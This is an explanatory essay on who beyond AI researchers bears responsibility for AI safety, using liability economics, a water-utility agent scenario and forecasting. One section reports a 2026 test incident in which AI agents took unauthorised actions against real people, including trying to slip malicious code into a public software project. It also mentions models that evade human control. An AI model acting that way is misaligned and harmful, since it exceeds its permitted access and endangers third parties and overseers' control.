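# Professional responsibility for AI safety beyond the AI research community

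## What a professional duty is, and why AI safety involves more than researchers

AI safety is work to prevent serious harm from AI systems, whether from accidents, misuse or the systems' own unintended behaviour. Published research on the subject is broader than public discussion, which often narrows the term to one danger, human extinction, and one group, researchers at AI companies. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Balint Gyevnar reviewed 383 peer-reviewed papers published up to November 2023. Kasirzadeh (2025) reports in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* that only a very small fraction dealt explicitly with extinction. The others concerned engineering problems and cybersecurity, and roughly two-thirds of the papers proposed or tested a concrete safeguard.

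A count of papers leaves out most of the people whose decisions affect AI safety. An engineer decides which valves a program may open, and a doctor accepts or overrides an AI system's diagnosis. Neither builds models, and neither would normally describe the job as AI safety. In *AI safety needs more than engineers*, written for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Avital encourages people without technical training to join AI safety organisations, for instance in communications or operations. That is separate from the duties people have in the jobs they already hold, which depend on their role between a model and the people it can hurt.

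The US Department of Homeland Security set out one version of that chain in November 2024, in a framework for AI in 16 critical infrastructure sectors. The framework addresses compute providers, developers, infrastructure owners and operators, civil society and the public sector. Federal News Network reported in *DHS unveils ‘practical’ AI responsibilities for critical infrastructure* that the framework is voluntary.

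A compute provider supplies the data centres and cloud services on which companies train and run AI. A developer trains an AI model or builds a product on one, so the term covers both the laboratory that makes a language model and the software firm that turns it into a tool for a particular trade. An infrastructure operator runs an essential service such as power, water, transport or telecommunications. The framework has no separate group for deployers or industry bodies. A deployer is any organisation that uses an AI system in its own work, such as a water company that schedules its pumps with AI or a law firm that drafts contracts with it. An industry body is an association of companies that shares information, writes standards or checks its members. WaterISAC, the water sector's information-sharing body, posted a notice for utilities within days of the framework's release, titled *DHS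 Unveils Framework for the Safe and Secure Deployment of AI* (2024).

### What makes an occupation a profession

A profession is an occupation with entry requirements, a code of conduct and a body that can discipline members. Under the Australian Council of Professions' 2003 definition in *What is a Profession?*, members also have special knowledge from high-level training and are prepared to use it in the interest of others.

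Michael Davis, in the encyclopedia entry *Profession and Professionalism*, defines a profession as a group in one occupation "voluntarily organized to earn a living by openly serving a certain moral ideal", and doing so to a higher standard than law, market and ordinary morality require. Pay and status do not make an occupation a profession under this definition. Technical managers have plenty of both but do not qualify because they share no ideal or code, whereas nurses qualify despite earning less. Davis also does not consider a licence essential, since some professions have no legal monopoly.

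Davis also explains why the duty binds. Someone hired because she is an engineer owes the job partly to the reputation other engineers earned by keeping to the profession's standards. If she does less than those standards require, she benefits from a shared practice while breaking its rules, which Davis counts as cheating. On this view the duty comes from membership in the profession, not from the employment contract. An employer in a hurry therefore cannot waive it, which is the main attraction of professional duties for AI safety. However, Davis's account gives outsiders no way to act when a member ignores the standards, so the disciplinary body matters more for enforcement than his definition suggests.

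Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, argued that AI development is not a profession in the sense that medicine is. Doctors share an aim, the patient's health, and have a fiduciary duty, a duty to put the patient's interests first. Employees of a private AI company owe that kind of duty to shareholders. Doctors have also had centuries to work out what a good doctor does, and review committees and licensing boards turn medicine's general principles into decisions about particular cases. Mittelstadt found the codes of the two big computing associations, the ACM and the IEEE, short and theoretical. He added that large teams build AI systems, that no single member fully understands the result, and that developers may never learn of the harm a design choice caused. He argued that medicine's standards gave people a way to judge negligence, though he did not claim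 they had prevented all of it.

*The social dilemma in artificial intelligence development* (2021) proposed unifying AI development into one profession, modelled on medicine, so that a developer could refuse unethical work without bearing the consequences alone. The ACM, a computing society, rejected licences for software engineers as "premature" and unlikely to improve quality or reliability, as *Prioritizing Policies for Furthering Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the United States* (2022) recounts. The people who know most about a model therefore need not belong to any profession, even though many of the engineers, doctors and lawyers who work with its outputs answer to a body that can end their careers.

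### Four things that "responsible" can mean

Arguments about who is responsible for AI often go wrong because people mean different things by "responsible". In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) separate these meanings using a scheme from the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart.

In the loosest sense, being responsible for a harm means having caused it. Porter and colleagues use a test from legal theory in which something is a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. A worn sensor and the person who skipped its inspection can both be causes under this test. Almost any serious accident has many causes in this sense, because a cause doesn't have to be the most important one.

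The task of preventing a harm comes with a person's role and concerns what they should do in the future. Porter and colleagues give criteria for assigning such a task well. Whoever assigns it should state it clearly and fit it to the context. The person must be able to carry it out with the support available, which rules out asking a driver to take over instantly from a self-driving car. The task also must not conflict with the person's other duties. *What's my role?* (2024) lists three failures in assigning tasks, drawn from an earlier analysis of high-criticality systems: nobody assigned the task, two parties both received it, or nobody told the person who held it.

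Liability is the legal obligation to pay for a harm, and it arises only after the harm occurs. Causing harm is not enough to make someone liable for negligence. The claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused damage within the scope of that duty. An employer can also be liable for an employee's wrong without having contributed to it.

Hart's remaining sense is moral responsibility. Porter and colleagues hold that blame is fair only if the person could have acted otherwise, could have foreseen the result, and fell short of a standard of care. Answering to a professional body is similar but more formal. The profession writes the standard down, and a panel of peers can reprimand members or bar them from practice. Unlike a court awarding damages, the panel can also act on dangerous conduct before it injures anyone.

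A person can be responsible in one sense but not in another. In 2018 an Uber test vehicle in self-driving mode killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona. The safety driver had been negligent, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment. Prosecutors did not charge Uber's self-driving unit, despite well-documented engineering failures. Porter and colleagues call the driver a "liability sink", meaning that the person nearest the accident absorbs the legal consequences of decisions others made earlier. The opposite risk is the problem of many hands, where it is hard to hold anyone responsible because many people each contributed a little. Blaming the machine does not help, because an AI system is neither a legal person nor, on the prevailing view, a moral agent, and so cannot owe anyone a duty even when it has a task.

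### Why safety is not a property of the model alone

In March 2024 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that a developer cannot make a model safe once and for all against most kinds of misuse (*AI safety is not a model property*, in their newsletter AI Snake Oil). If a developer could, most of the other people involved in AI safety would have little to do.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is phishing, the use of fraudulent email to steal passwords or money. A phishing email might mention a project deadline and ask the recipient to open an attachment. The text reads like ordinary office mail, and only the attachment, which the model never receives, is malicious. When an honest user and a criminal send the same request, a model with no other information has to treat them alike, so it either helps the criminal or refuses the honest user. More training does not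 solve this, because the request does not contain the information needed to tell them apart. Narayanan and Kapoor make the same point about homework, which looks like any other question, and about disinformation, where a propagandist can ask for an accurate news summary and add the misleading context afterwards.

They concluded that the main defences against misuse belong where attackers use the output. For phishing, that means email scanners and lists of blocked web addresses. They also thought it was easier to identify an abusive customer afterwards, from hundreds of queries, than to judge each query as it arrives.

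The essay is mostly about misuse and presents its argument as weaker for accidents. Safety engineering has an older tradition of dealing with accidents. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) notes that safety engineers have traditionally assessed a system in its context of use, an approach the paper calls "downstream" safety. For a self-driving car, that context includes the road layout, the speed limits and the weather. An engineer in that tradition would find it odd to certify a car's software without considering where the car will drive.

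Others extended the case from single products to whole societies. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) argued that controlling which models exist becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that societies should also learn to avoid, defend against and remedy harmful uses. In November 2026 Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan made a similar argument in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, though they expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly. They favour a broad portfolio of defences that includes alignment, the effort to make a model behave as intended, and they call resilience the most neglected part. Their argument is one of four founding theses for their new research organisation, STABL, so it is better read as a statement of priorities than as a measured result. But if they are right that highly capable models will stay widely available, much safety work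 falls to people who have no control over the models.

### Dangers that are best stopped in the model

Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that some safety measures make sense for the model and others for the system or its deployment, and that blanket statements either way are unhelpful. Narayanan and Kapoor had already allowed exceptions. For example, a model should refuse to make sexual images of children because they are harmful whatever anyone does with them.

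A correction they added to the essay concedes rather more. They had first listed non-consensual intimate images as another exception, and withdrew the example after a reader pointed out that a model cannot tell whether the person shown has consented. But they went on to say that refusing *all* such images is a worthwhile trade for many developers, while refusing all emails is not. So a model without context can still be the right place for a safeguard, provided that wrong refusals cost little. As a rough formula, refusing a whole class of requests pays when

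p × H > (1 − p) × B

where p is the share of those requests that come from people with harmful aims, H is the harm that one refusal actually prevents, and B is what an honest user loses by a refusal. If one request in 10,000 is malicious, H has to be about 10,000 times B. Phishing fails the test easily, since criminals can write their own emails and scanners catch many of them. Help with a weapon that could kill thousands might pass it even at a much smaller p, if the model's help really made the difference.

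The argument from context is weaker still when the danger is the model's own behaviour. McDermid and colleagues use "upstream" safety for questions that arise before any particular application, and their examples include a model's ability to evade human control. A customer is unlikely to find such a tendency and cannot train it away. The developer can do both, at least in principle, and one repair reaches every customer. *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance* (Korzekwa, 2023) criticises many policy proposals for ignoring the realities of safely *creating* powerful AI. Unlike a faulty toaster, a model that can evade control might do damage during the developer's own tests, when there is no deployer to guard against it.

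The two sides disagree more about how to divide effort than about principle. Someone who expects most serious harm to come from misuse and careless installation will want to spend money on hospitals, utilities and banks. Someone who mainly fears uncontrollable models will want funding and regulation to focus on developers. In either case, developers have duties that nobody else can perform, and so do the people who know the site where a system is installed.

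### A water utility buys an AI agent

An imaginary water utility serving a mid-sized city buys an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks with limited supervision, from a software company. The software company rents access to the underlying language model from the developer that trained it, whose systems run in a compute provider's data centres. The agent reads the utility's sensors, predicts demand and plans the pumping. It can send commands to the utility's operational technology, the computers and controllers that run the pumps and valves. The utility lets the agent change pump schedules on its own, but a human operator must approve any change to the chlorine dose.

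The vendor Xylem Vue is promoting AI agents for water utilities. Water Online's *Agentic AI Takes The Next Step In Addressing The Water Sector's Challenges*, which carries the vendor's own account, gives retirements as one reason for the interest, citing an estimate that more than 30% of US water professionals will retire by 2030. The industry body SWAN plans to publish a guidebook in January 2027 on where agents have worked and where utilities should avoid them. Its working group includes staff from Toronto Water, engineering firms and software vendors, according to Water Online's *SWAN Agentic AI Guidebook*.

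Suppose the agent recommends cutting the chlorine dose by a fifth. This may be sound advice if the chlorine sensor is accurate, but if the sensor has drifted and reads too high, the cut could let bacteria through to the taps. The recommendation would be worded the same way in both cases, so somebody has to know about the sensor. The people involved know very different things.

| Who | What they can see | What they can change |
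|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training and test results; patterns of use across many customers | The model's behaviour; whether to withdraw a version |
| Software company | The agent's instructions, tools and logs | Which commands the agent can send; approval steps; the stop function |
| Compute provider | Outages and unusual account activity | Continuity of service; suspension of an account |
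| Utility managers | Budget, staffing, the vendor's promises | Whether to buy; which decisions need a human |
| Control engineers | Pumps, controllers, network connections | The agent's access; fixed limits on the dose; manual backup |
| Operators on shift | Live readings, alarms, the state of the plant | Approval or rejection; a switch to manual control |
| Lawyers and accountants | Contracts, incident records, maintenance spending | Contract terms; what the utility discloses |
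| Auditors | Documents and test records the utility shows them | The opinion that others rely on |
| Insurers | Claims from many utilities | Price and conditions of cover |
| Forecasters | Trends in AI capability and in attacks | The estimates on which others plan |
| Regulators | Water-quality and incident reports | Rules, inspections, penalties |
| Industry body | Incidents that members share | Standards and warnings |
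| Doctors and public health staff | Clusters of illness | How soon the utility and the public hear of them |

The developer may know that its model tends to rely on a single bad reading, but it doesn't know about this sensor. The control engineers cannot retrain the model, but they know the sensor and can set a minimum dose in the controller that no software command overrides. This inexpensive measure protects the city against sensor drift, errors by the AI agent and mistakes by a hurried operator, and it requires no knowledge of AI.

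Other safeguards are easy to lose because they need two or three parties to cooperate. Tsipursky (2026) gives an example in the title *A Water Utility's AI Stop Command Must Reach Every Pending Task*. An agent may have queued a dozen jobs before an operator presses stop, and if the command halts only the current one, the rest go ahead. The software company has to build a stop function that clears the queue, the control engineers have to test it on their own equipment, and the operators need to know what it leaves running. If each assumes that another has checked, the duty is unassigned in the sense that *What's my role?* describes. Approval steps carry a similar risk. Water Online's *Human-AI Integration Is Redefining Digital Water Management Operations* repeats Xylem Vue's claim that operators can customise agent systems and define which critical decisions need human validation. If a utility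 accepts the default settings without review, the vendor has in effect made a choice that belonged to the utility's managers.

Suppose the sensor drifts at three in the morning, the operator approves the cut while dealing with several other alarms, and people fall ill. The causes include the sensor, the missed calibration, the agent's design and the approval. The maintenance crew and the control engineers were as responsible for preventing the harm as the operator was. In *Building The Augmented Operator*, Newton wants certified operators to supervise automation and question model outputs, which is reasonable only if they have time during the shift and a second reading to compare. A licensed engineer who approved a design without a minimum dose might have to answer to a licensing board, but the programmers who built the agent may not have one. Who compensates the people who fell ill depends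 on contracts and local law.

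## How to decide who should carry a safety duty

If contaminated water made people ill in the imaginary city, an investigator could list a dozen parties who might have prevented it. Deciding in advance which of them should have the duty requires criteria. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) uses three: capability (the skills and resources an actor has for dealing with a risk), obligation (how far the actor ought to take the lead) and causal influence (how far the actor causes or contributes to the harm).

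In the chlorine example, the control engineers and the developer would carry the duty based on capability. The operator who approved the cut and whoever skipped the sensor's calibration would carry it based on causal influence. Saeri and colleagues also describe causal influence more broadly, to include anyone whose failure to act lets the harm happen. A regulator that never inspected the plant would then carry the duty too.

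Obligation is an awkward test for deciding who should carry a safety duty, because it assumes an answer to that question. A claim of obligation needs an independent basis, such as a statute, a contract, a professional code or the fact that one party profits from creating the risk.

The tests can also conflict. The operator on shift had a large causal influence but could not tell that the sensor had drifted, so a duty to catch the error would not meet Porter and colleagues' condition that the person can carry out the task. In *The Conscience Fallacy*, Singhal (2026) would hold people accountable according to their knowledge, authority and ability to intervene.

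None of these tests takes account of what prevention costs. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), Guido Calabresi, a legal scholar who later became a US federal judge, argued that accident law should minimise the cost of accidents plus the cost of avoiding them. A loss should therefore often fall on the least-cost avoider, the party that can prevent the harm most cheaply. In a 1972 article, Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff restated the test as a search for the party best placed to compare the cost of an accident with the cost of preventing it, and to act on the answer. A court using this version makes that party pay for accidents and leaves it to work out the right precaution.

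The least-cost avoider, the party that can prevent a harm at the lowest cost, can change with the number of sites using the same model. One utility can cheaply set a minimum dose in its controller. But if a thousand utilities each had to spend $5,000 guarding against the same flaw in a model, a $1 million repair by the developer would save $4 million.

### When two parties can both take care

Calabresi's test works best when one party's precaution makes the other's unnecessary. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, analysed accidents in which both parties can take care, notably in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). Some invented numbers show how the reasoning works. An accident would do harm of 100. The developer can test its agent more thoroughly at a cost of 2. The operator, here the utility as a whole and not the person on shift, can maintain its sensors and staff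 the control room properly at a cost of 1. The quantity to minimise is

total cost = developer's care + operator's care + p × 100

where p is the chance of the accident.

| Who takes care | Cost of care | Chance of accident | Expected harm | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 10% | 10 | 10 |
| Developer only | 2 | 6% | 6 | 8 |
| Operator only | 1 | 7% | 7 | 8 |
| Both | 3 | 2% | 2 | 5 |

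The total is lowest, at 5, when both act. Looking for a single least-cost avoider is a mistake here, because the total is 8 if only one party acts, whichever it is. The precautions also reinforce each other. The operator's care reduces the risk by three percentage points if the developer has done nothing, and by four if the developer has done its testing. If both together reduced the risk only to 5.5%, the total would be 8.5, and it would be better for only one to act.

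Liability rules influence these choices by determining who pays for accidents. Under strict liability, the basis of much product liability law, the developer would pay for all the harm however careful it had been. It expects to lose 10 without care and 8 with it (2 for the care and 6 for the remaining harm), so it takes care. The operator would pay 1 for its own precautions and nothing for accidents, so it takes no precautions. The total cost is 8, even though the operator could have prevented four units of harm by spending one.

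Under a negligence rule, the developer pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Taking care costs it 2 and frees it from liability, while carelessness would cost it 7 if the operator is careful and 10 if not. When the developer has taken care, any remaining loss stays with whoever suffers it. If that is the operator, for example because the accident wrecks the utility's own pumps, the operator bears 6 if it is careless and 3 if it is careful (1 for care plus 2 in remaining losses). Both parties therefore take care, and the total cost falls to 5.

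This works only because the operator is the victim. If the victims are the people who drink the water, a negligence rule on the developer alone gives the operator no financial reason to take care, and the total goes back to 8. Making the operator liable for its own negligence too fixes this, since carelessness would cost it 6 and care only 1. The victims would still get nothing for accidents that happen despite everyone's care. To compensate them, the law could make the developer pay every victim and let the developer recover the money from a careless operator. The operator again compares 6 with 1, while the developer compares 7 with 2 + 2 = 4, so both take care.

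A contract might have the same effect. Under strict liability, the developer gains 4 from operator care that costs 1. It could therefore offer a discount to utilities that maintain their sensors, but it would have to check that they do.

Negligence rules make people careful but don't make them cut back on risky activities, a weakness that Shavell emphasised. Suppose an installation is worth 4 to the developer and the utility together, their care costs 3, and townspeople bear the remaining harm of 2. The installation goes ahead because its value to the developer and the utility exceeds the 3 they pay, even though its full cost is 5.

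Strict liability works poorly when a company cannot pay full damages. A developer with assets of 30 expects to lose 3 if it skips testing (10% of 30) and 3.8 if it tests (2 for the testing plus 6% of 30), so it skips testing. Under negligence, the same developer still tests, but the margin is small if the operator is careful, because testing costs 2 and skipping it has an expected cost of 2.1. Nuclear liability law addresses the risk that companies cannot pay by requiring plant operators to hold financial cover.

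Nobody can fill in this table with reliable numbers for a real AI agent. A court applying a negligence rule would also have to decide what counts as reasonable testing for a technology that changes every few months. Still, a regulator can use the model to ask whether one party's care is worth its cost after the other has done its part, which is a better question than whose care costs least.

### Many hands and the nearest human

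A negligence rule also depends on finding out who was careless. In a 1980 article on public officials, the political theorist Dennis Thompson named the problem of many hands. He preferred to judge each official by what they had contributed, allowing for excuses such as ignorance or compulsion. He rejected automatically blaming the person at the top, as well as blaming the institution as a whole.

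It is harder to identify who is responsible for a flaw in a trained model. Singhal lists four ways people shape a model's behavior: the data, people's rankings of its outputs, the principles its developer wrote for it, and the thresholds that decide which safeguards surround it. Training merges much of this into one set of numbers. A flaw in a ranking guideline can therefore affect every customer at once, and nobody may be able to trace it to the person who wrote the guideline.

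An accident may happen without anyone having been careless. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) point out that accidents can happen when every component works as specified, because the danger lies in how the components interact. They also argue that many current approaches to AI safety end up shifting responsibility onto front-line developers or the people who use the products.

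Blame often falls on whoever was closest, a person Porter and colleagues call a "liability sink". *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) had earlier compared this person, who may have had little control over the system, to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Unlike a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver, the person who takes the blame protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from a tank that stayed full throughout. They believed there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, and a presidential commission concluded that without human failures the accident would have been minor. The operators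 did make the accident worse, but they were acting on wrong information from a control room other people had designed, and managers had known for weeks about the clogging that started the sequence.

The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona, fits the idea of a moral crumple zone less well. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, the road was dry and lit when the car hit Elaine Herzberg at 9:58 p.m. on 18 March. WUNC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* (2019) reports that the system had not recognised her as a jaywalking pedestrian and that Uber had not designed the system's braking to avoid an imminent collision.

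Fortune (2019) reported that the safety driver was watching a video on a mobile device. She had a clear task and neglected it, so blaming her was partly justified. But less than five months before the crash, Uber had cut back to one safety driver per test car, while competitors such as Cruise used two. The unit running the tests had no separate safety division and no formal safety plan. Uber later told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before impact.

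Uber made all of those decisions, but prosecutors charged only the driver. In the worked example, this is like making the operator pay for everything. The operator then takes care, the developer saves its 2, and the total is 8. The real incentive is probably even weaker, because an individual driver cannot pay damages on that scale or redesign the brakes.

Singhal describes the opposite pattern, in which people say a model "went rogue" and blame the machine, "in explanation if not in law". Their account then leaves out the companies and staff behind it. Singhal is arguing about how laws and company policies describe failure, and does not measure how often this happens.

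### A test that reached real people

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was running a routine evaluation of hacking skills. In 10 of 122 runs, AI agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* attributes 17 of these actions to Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 and the other two to an OpenAI model. AISI found no real-world harm from them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of 43 runs.

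The agent acted without human instruction, as the cybersecurity news site The Record emphasised, but several human decisions had made its actions possible. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking, as testers commonly did to measure a model's full ability. AISI acknowledged that it had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and had not revisited that judgement quickly enough. Its general security monitoring was not designed to follow the test as it ran. In some runs, errors in the instructions also led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed. AISI did not consider these errors a full explanation, because agents sometimes behaved the same way with correct instructions.

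In the worked example, both the tester and the developer could have taken more care. AISI already used finer network controls in all its other evaluations, which suggests that they were practical here too. They would also have limited the damage from any model. The developer's duty is to find and correct the tendency itself, which protects users outside AISI's tests. In an October follow-up, AISI (2026) wrote that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected, and investigated how failures in the model's alignment had contributed. Giving each party its own duty prevents either from relying on the other's precautions.

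In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, and a human maintainer who had no part in the test refused it. AISI conceded that several cases had come close to causing harm and that human vigilance had prevented it. If the maintainer had accepted the code, it would have been easy to blame them for approving it.

### How AI experts divide responsibility

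The three tests at the start of this section come from the largest attempt so far to ask experts who should deal with AI's risks. Saeri and colleagues, who published it in June 2026, surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries using the Delphi method, in which people answer the same questions anonymously in several rounds and see one another's answers and reasons between rounds. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. To qualify, experts needed at least two years in a relevant role or three substantial research contributions.

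The survey covered 24 risks, including fraud, discrimination, cyberattacks and AI systems pursuing goals of their own. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people assessed each one. For every risk they scored seven kinds of actor:

- developers of general-purpose models
- developers of specialised systems
- deployers
- infrastructure providers, which supply computing or data
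- governance actors, meaning governments, regulators and standards bodies
- users
- affected stakeholders, such as members of the public who feel the effects of AI without necessarily using it

The responsibility scale ran from 1 ("not at all responsible") to 5 ("primarily responsible"). A similar scale measured how vulnerable each actor was.

General-purpose developers received median responsibility ratings of 4 to 5 for nearly all 24 risks, and governance actors did for most of them. The public's medians were mostly 2 to 3, and users' were at most 3 ("moderately" responsible). Users and the public had the highest vulnerability ratings, at 4 to 5 for nearly every risk.

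The responsibility of compute providers, which the survey grouped with data suppliers as infrastructure providers, is less clear. Saeri and colleagues call infrastructure providers' responsibility "comparatively low" in one passage. In another, they write that deployers, infrastructure providers and users all bear moderate to high responsibility across many risks, which is also hard to reconcile with the result for users. They give no overall median for infrastructure providers' responsibility in the text, and the median of 2 they report for most risks is for vulnerability.

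The experts' comments help explain the scores. One wrote, "I cannot overstate how much more responsible the 'upstream' actors are", and compared AI developers with social media platforms. Another disagreed, arguing that users of a general-purpose tool should carry more of the responsibility, because a knife maker held responsible for every stabbing would end up selling blunt knives. A third thought infrastructure providers were highly responsible for discrimination by AI, because they control which models and checking tools their customers can get, and at what price. Saeri and colleagues think such disagreements are largely about values, so more data might not resolve them.

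The experts put the chance of a catastrophe within five years at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks if organisations continued their existing practices. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. They estimated that five risks would remain above 10% even with practical, cost-effective safeguards. These figures are averages of personal estimates by specialists in AI risk, who Saeri and colleagues warn may be more worried than other experts. Most of the sample (79%) came from Europe and North America.

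The survey merged capability, obligation and causal influence into one score, which is a bigger problem for assigning duties. The comments suggest that experts gave similar scores for different reasons. One rated developers highly because "they decide the model design", which concerns capability and causal influence. Another wrote of governments that "it ultimately falls on them to protect the public", which concerns obligation. A regulator could score 5 on that basis even if none of its employees can test a model.

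Saeri and colleagues also did not ask what precautions would cost or whether they would work, so their ratings are not enough to identify a least-cost avoider. They did not ask about professions either. A hospital, a bank and a water company all count as deployers, and the categories do not separate the manager who buys an AI system from the doctor or engineer who relies on it. Auditors and insurers do not clearly belong to any of the seven groups.

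## Forecasters

Forecasters estimate how likely AI is to cause various harms. A utility deciding how much to spend guarding against bad AI advice needs to know roughly how likely that advice is, and a regulator deciding whether to allow a new model needs similar estimates for much larger harms. Some forecasters work inside banks, insurers and nuclear plants, usually under another job title. Others compete in public tournaments that rank them by accuracy. The best performers in a long research programme led by the psychologist Philip Tetlock became known as superforecasters.

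Tournament forecasting has no entry exam, shared code of conduct or panel that can expel members, so it isn't a profession in the way medicine is. A forecaster's standing depends on their track record, which works well for some questions and very badly for others.

### From a worry to a decision

Nobody can score the worry that AI agents could make the water unsafe, so a forecaster would turn it into a question with a date, a threshold and someone to settle the answer. For example, will a national regulator publish a report before 31 December 2027 attributing at least 100 cases of illness to an AI system's command or recommendation at a water utility? One flaw in this question is that an outbreak nobody investigates would count as a No.

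Vague questions make forecasts hard to interpret later. In 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the chance that things go "really, really badly" with AI at 25%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) presents this as a 25% chance of human extinction within a few decades, which is a much stronger claim. Where no agreed measure exists, question writers sometimes ask what people will think in the future. The institute, which runs forecasting tournaments and panels, asked one panel whether more than half its members would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that outperforms most professionals at non-physical work) exists. That question has a clear answer, but the answer depends partly on who is on the panel.

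The next job is to gather estimates, usually in private before any discussion, so that the most confident speaker doesn't sway the group. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' work, says in its post *Not So Fast* that randomised trials have shown that teams consistently outperform individuals.

Someone then has to combine the estimates, and the result can depend heavily on the method. Suppose five people put the chance of a disaster at 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1% and 10%. The median is 0.5% and the mean is about 2.4%, nearly five times higher. The median ignores how extreme the last person's estimate is, which is sensible if she is careless, but not if she is the only one who has seen the plant.

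Scoring comes once the answers are known. The most common measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (f − o)²

Here N is the number of questions, f is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0 and the worst possible is 1. These are invented forecasts for the imaginary water utility:

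| Question for the coming year | Outcome | Forecaster A | Penalty | Forecaster B | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will the utility extend the agent to a second plant? | Yes | 80% | 0.04 | 60% | 0.16 |
| Will operators switch the agent off for over a day? | No | 30% | 0.09 | 40% | 0.16 |
| Will the vendor withdraw a version of the agent? | Yes | 10% | 0.81 | 40% | 0.36 |
| Average (Brier score) | | | 0.31 | | 0.23 |

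Forecaster A was closer on two questions out of three but still did worse, because one confident miss carried a large penalty. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25, which is better than A's score. The formula also encourages honest forecasts, because someone who believes the chance is p expects a penalty of p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f², which is smallest when the stated forecast f equals p.

Finally, a forecast has to change what somebody does, ideally under a rule set in advance. Suppose a failure would cost $10 billion and a safeguard that removes the risk costs $30 million a year. The safeguard pays for itself if the annual chance of failure is above 0.3%, so it is worth buying if the forecast is 1% but not if it is 0.1%, at least on cost alone.

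### Why scores say little about rare disasters

Scoring barely separates a 1% forecast of a disaster within a year from a 0.1% forecast. If the year passes without the disaster, the Brier penalties are 0.0001 and 0.000001 respectively, and both forecasts look superb. If the disaster happens, the penalties are 0.980 and 0.998, and both look terrible.

Years without a disaster do little to show whether the annual risk is 1% or 0.1%. Ten quiet years in a row have about a 90% chance of occurring if the risk is 1%, and a 99% chance if it is 0.1%. A quiet century is more informative, since its probability is 37% at the higher risk and 90% at the lower. It would take roughly 330 quiet years for the record to favour the lower forecast by 20 to 1, and only if the risk stayed the same throughout, which no one expects of AI. A single disaster would favour the higher forecast by 10 to 1, but that evidence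 would come rather late to be useful. Other scoring formulas penalise the 0.1% forecaster more heavily after a disaster, but none can make quiet years more informative.

Forecasts of rare failures can be tested sooner when many sites run the same system. If a thousand utilities run the same agent, an annual risk of 1% at each means about ten failures a year, and 0.1% means about one. A year of honest reporting would usually show which estimate was closer, though failures caused by a flaw in the shared model might all occur in the same week. Forecasters can also be scored on near misses, such as dangerous commands that an operator rejected. Global catastrophes can't be counted across a thousand sites, so for the largest risks the evidence about a forecaster's skill is always indirect.

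### Experts and superforecasters on AI

The organisers of the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tried to improve forecasts of such catastrophes by having participants debate them. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes how 169 forecasters, roughly half of them superforecasters and half experts, worked through four stages over four months. They forecast alone, then in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading another team's reasoning. The organisers rewarded accuracy and rationales that improved other people's forecasts.

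*Forecasting existential risks* (Karger et al., 2023) reports large disagreements and "minimal convergence" between experts and superforecasters, with the widest gap on AI. An AI-generated summary on the Longterm Wiki gives the median expert's estimate of the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 as 3% and the median superforecaster's as 0.38%, a roughly eightfold difference after millions of words of debate between people with money at stake. Karger et al. could not explain why rational forecasters failed to persuade one another.

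By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 shorter-range questions out of the 172 were known, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found superforecasters and experts about equally accurate overall, but the experts did clearly better on AI. According to the Longterm Wiki's summary, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the AI advances that happened, while experts gave 24.6%. Both figures were too low. The experts' better result on AI doesn't show that they were right about extinction, because someone can foresee rapid progress and still be wrong that it will kill everyone.

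The institute's newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, has repeatedly surveyed experts, superforecasters and members of the public since the summer of 2025. In one question, respondents rate how important AI will be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where electricity rates an 8 and agriculture a 9. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compares answers from people who responded in both 2025 and April–May 2026. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, so the gap between them halved in nine months. Events seem to have changed the superforecasters' minds after argument had failed to, although the size of AI's impact is easier to agree on than the chance of extinction.

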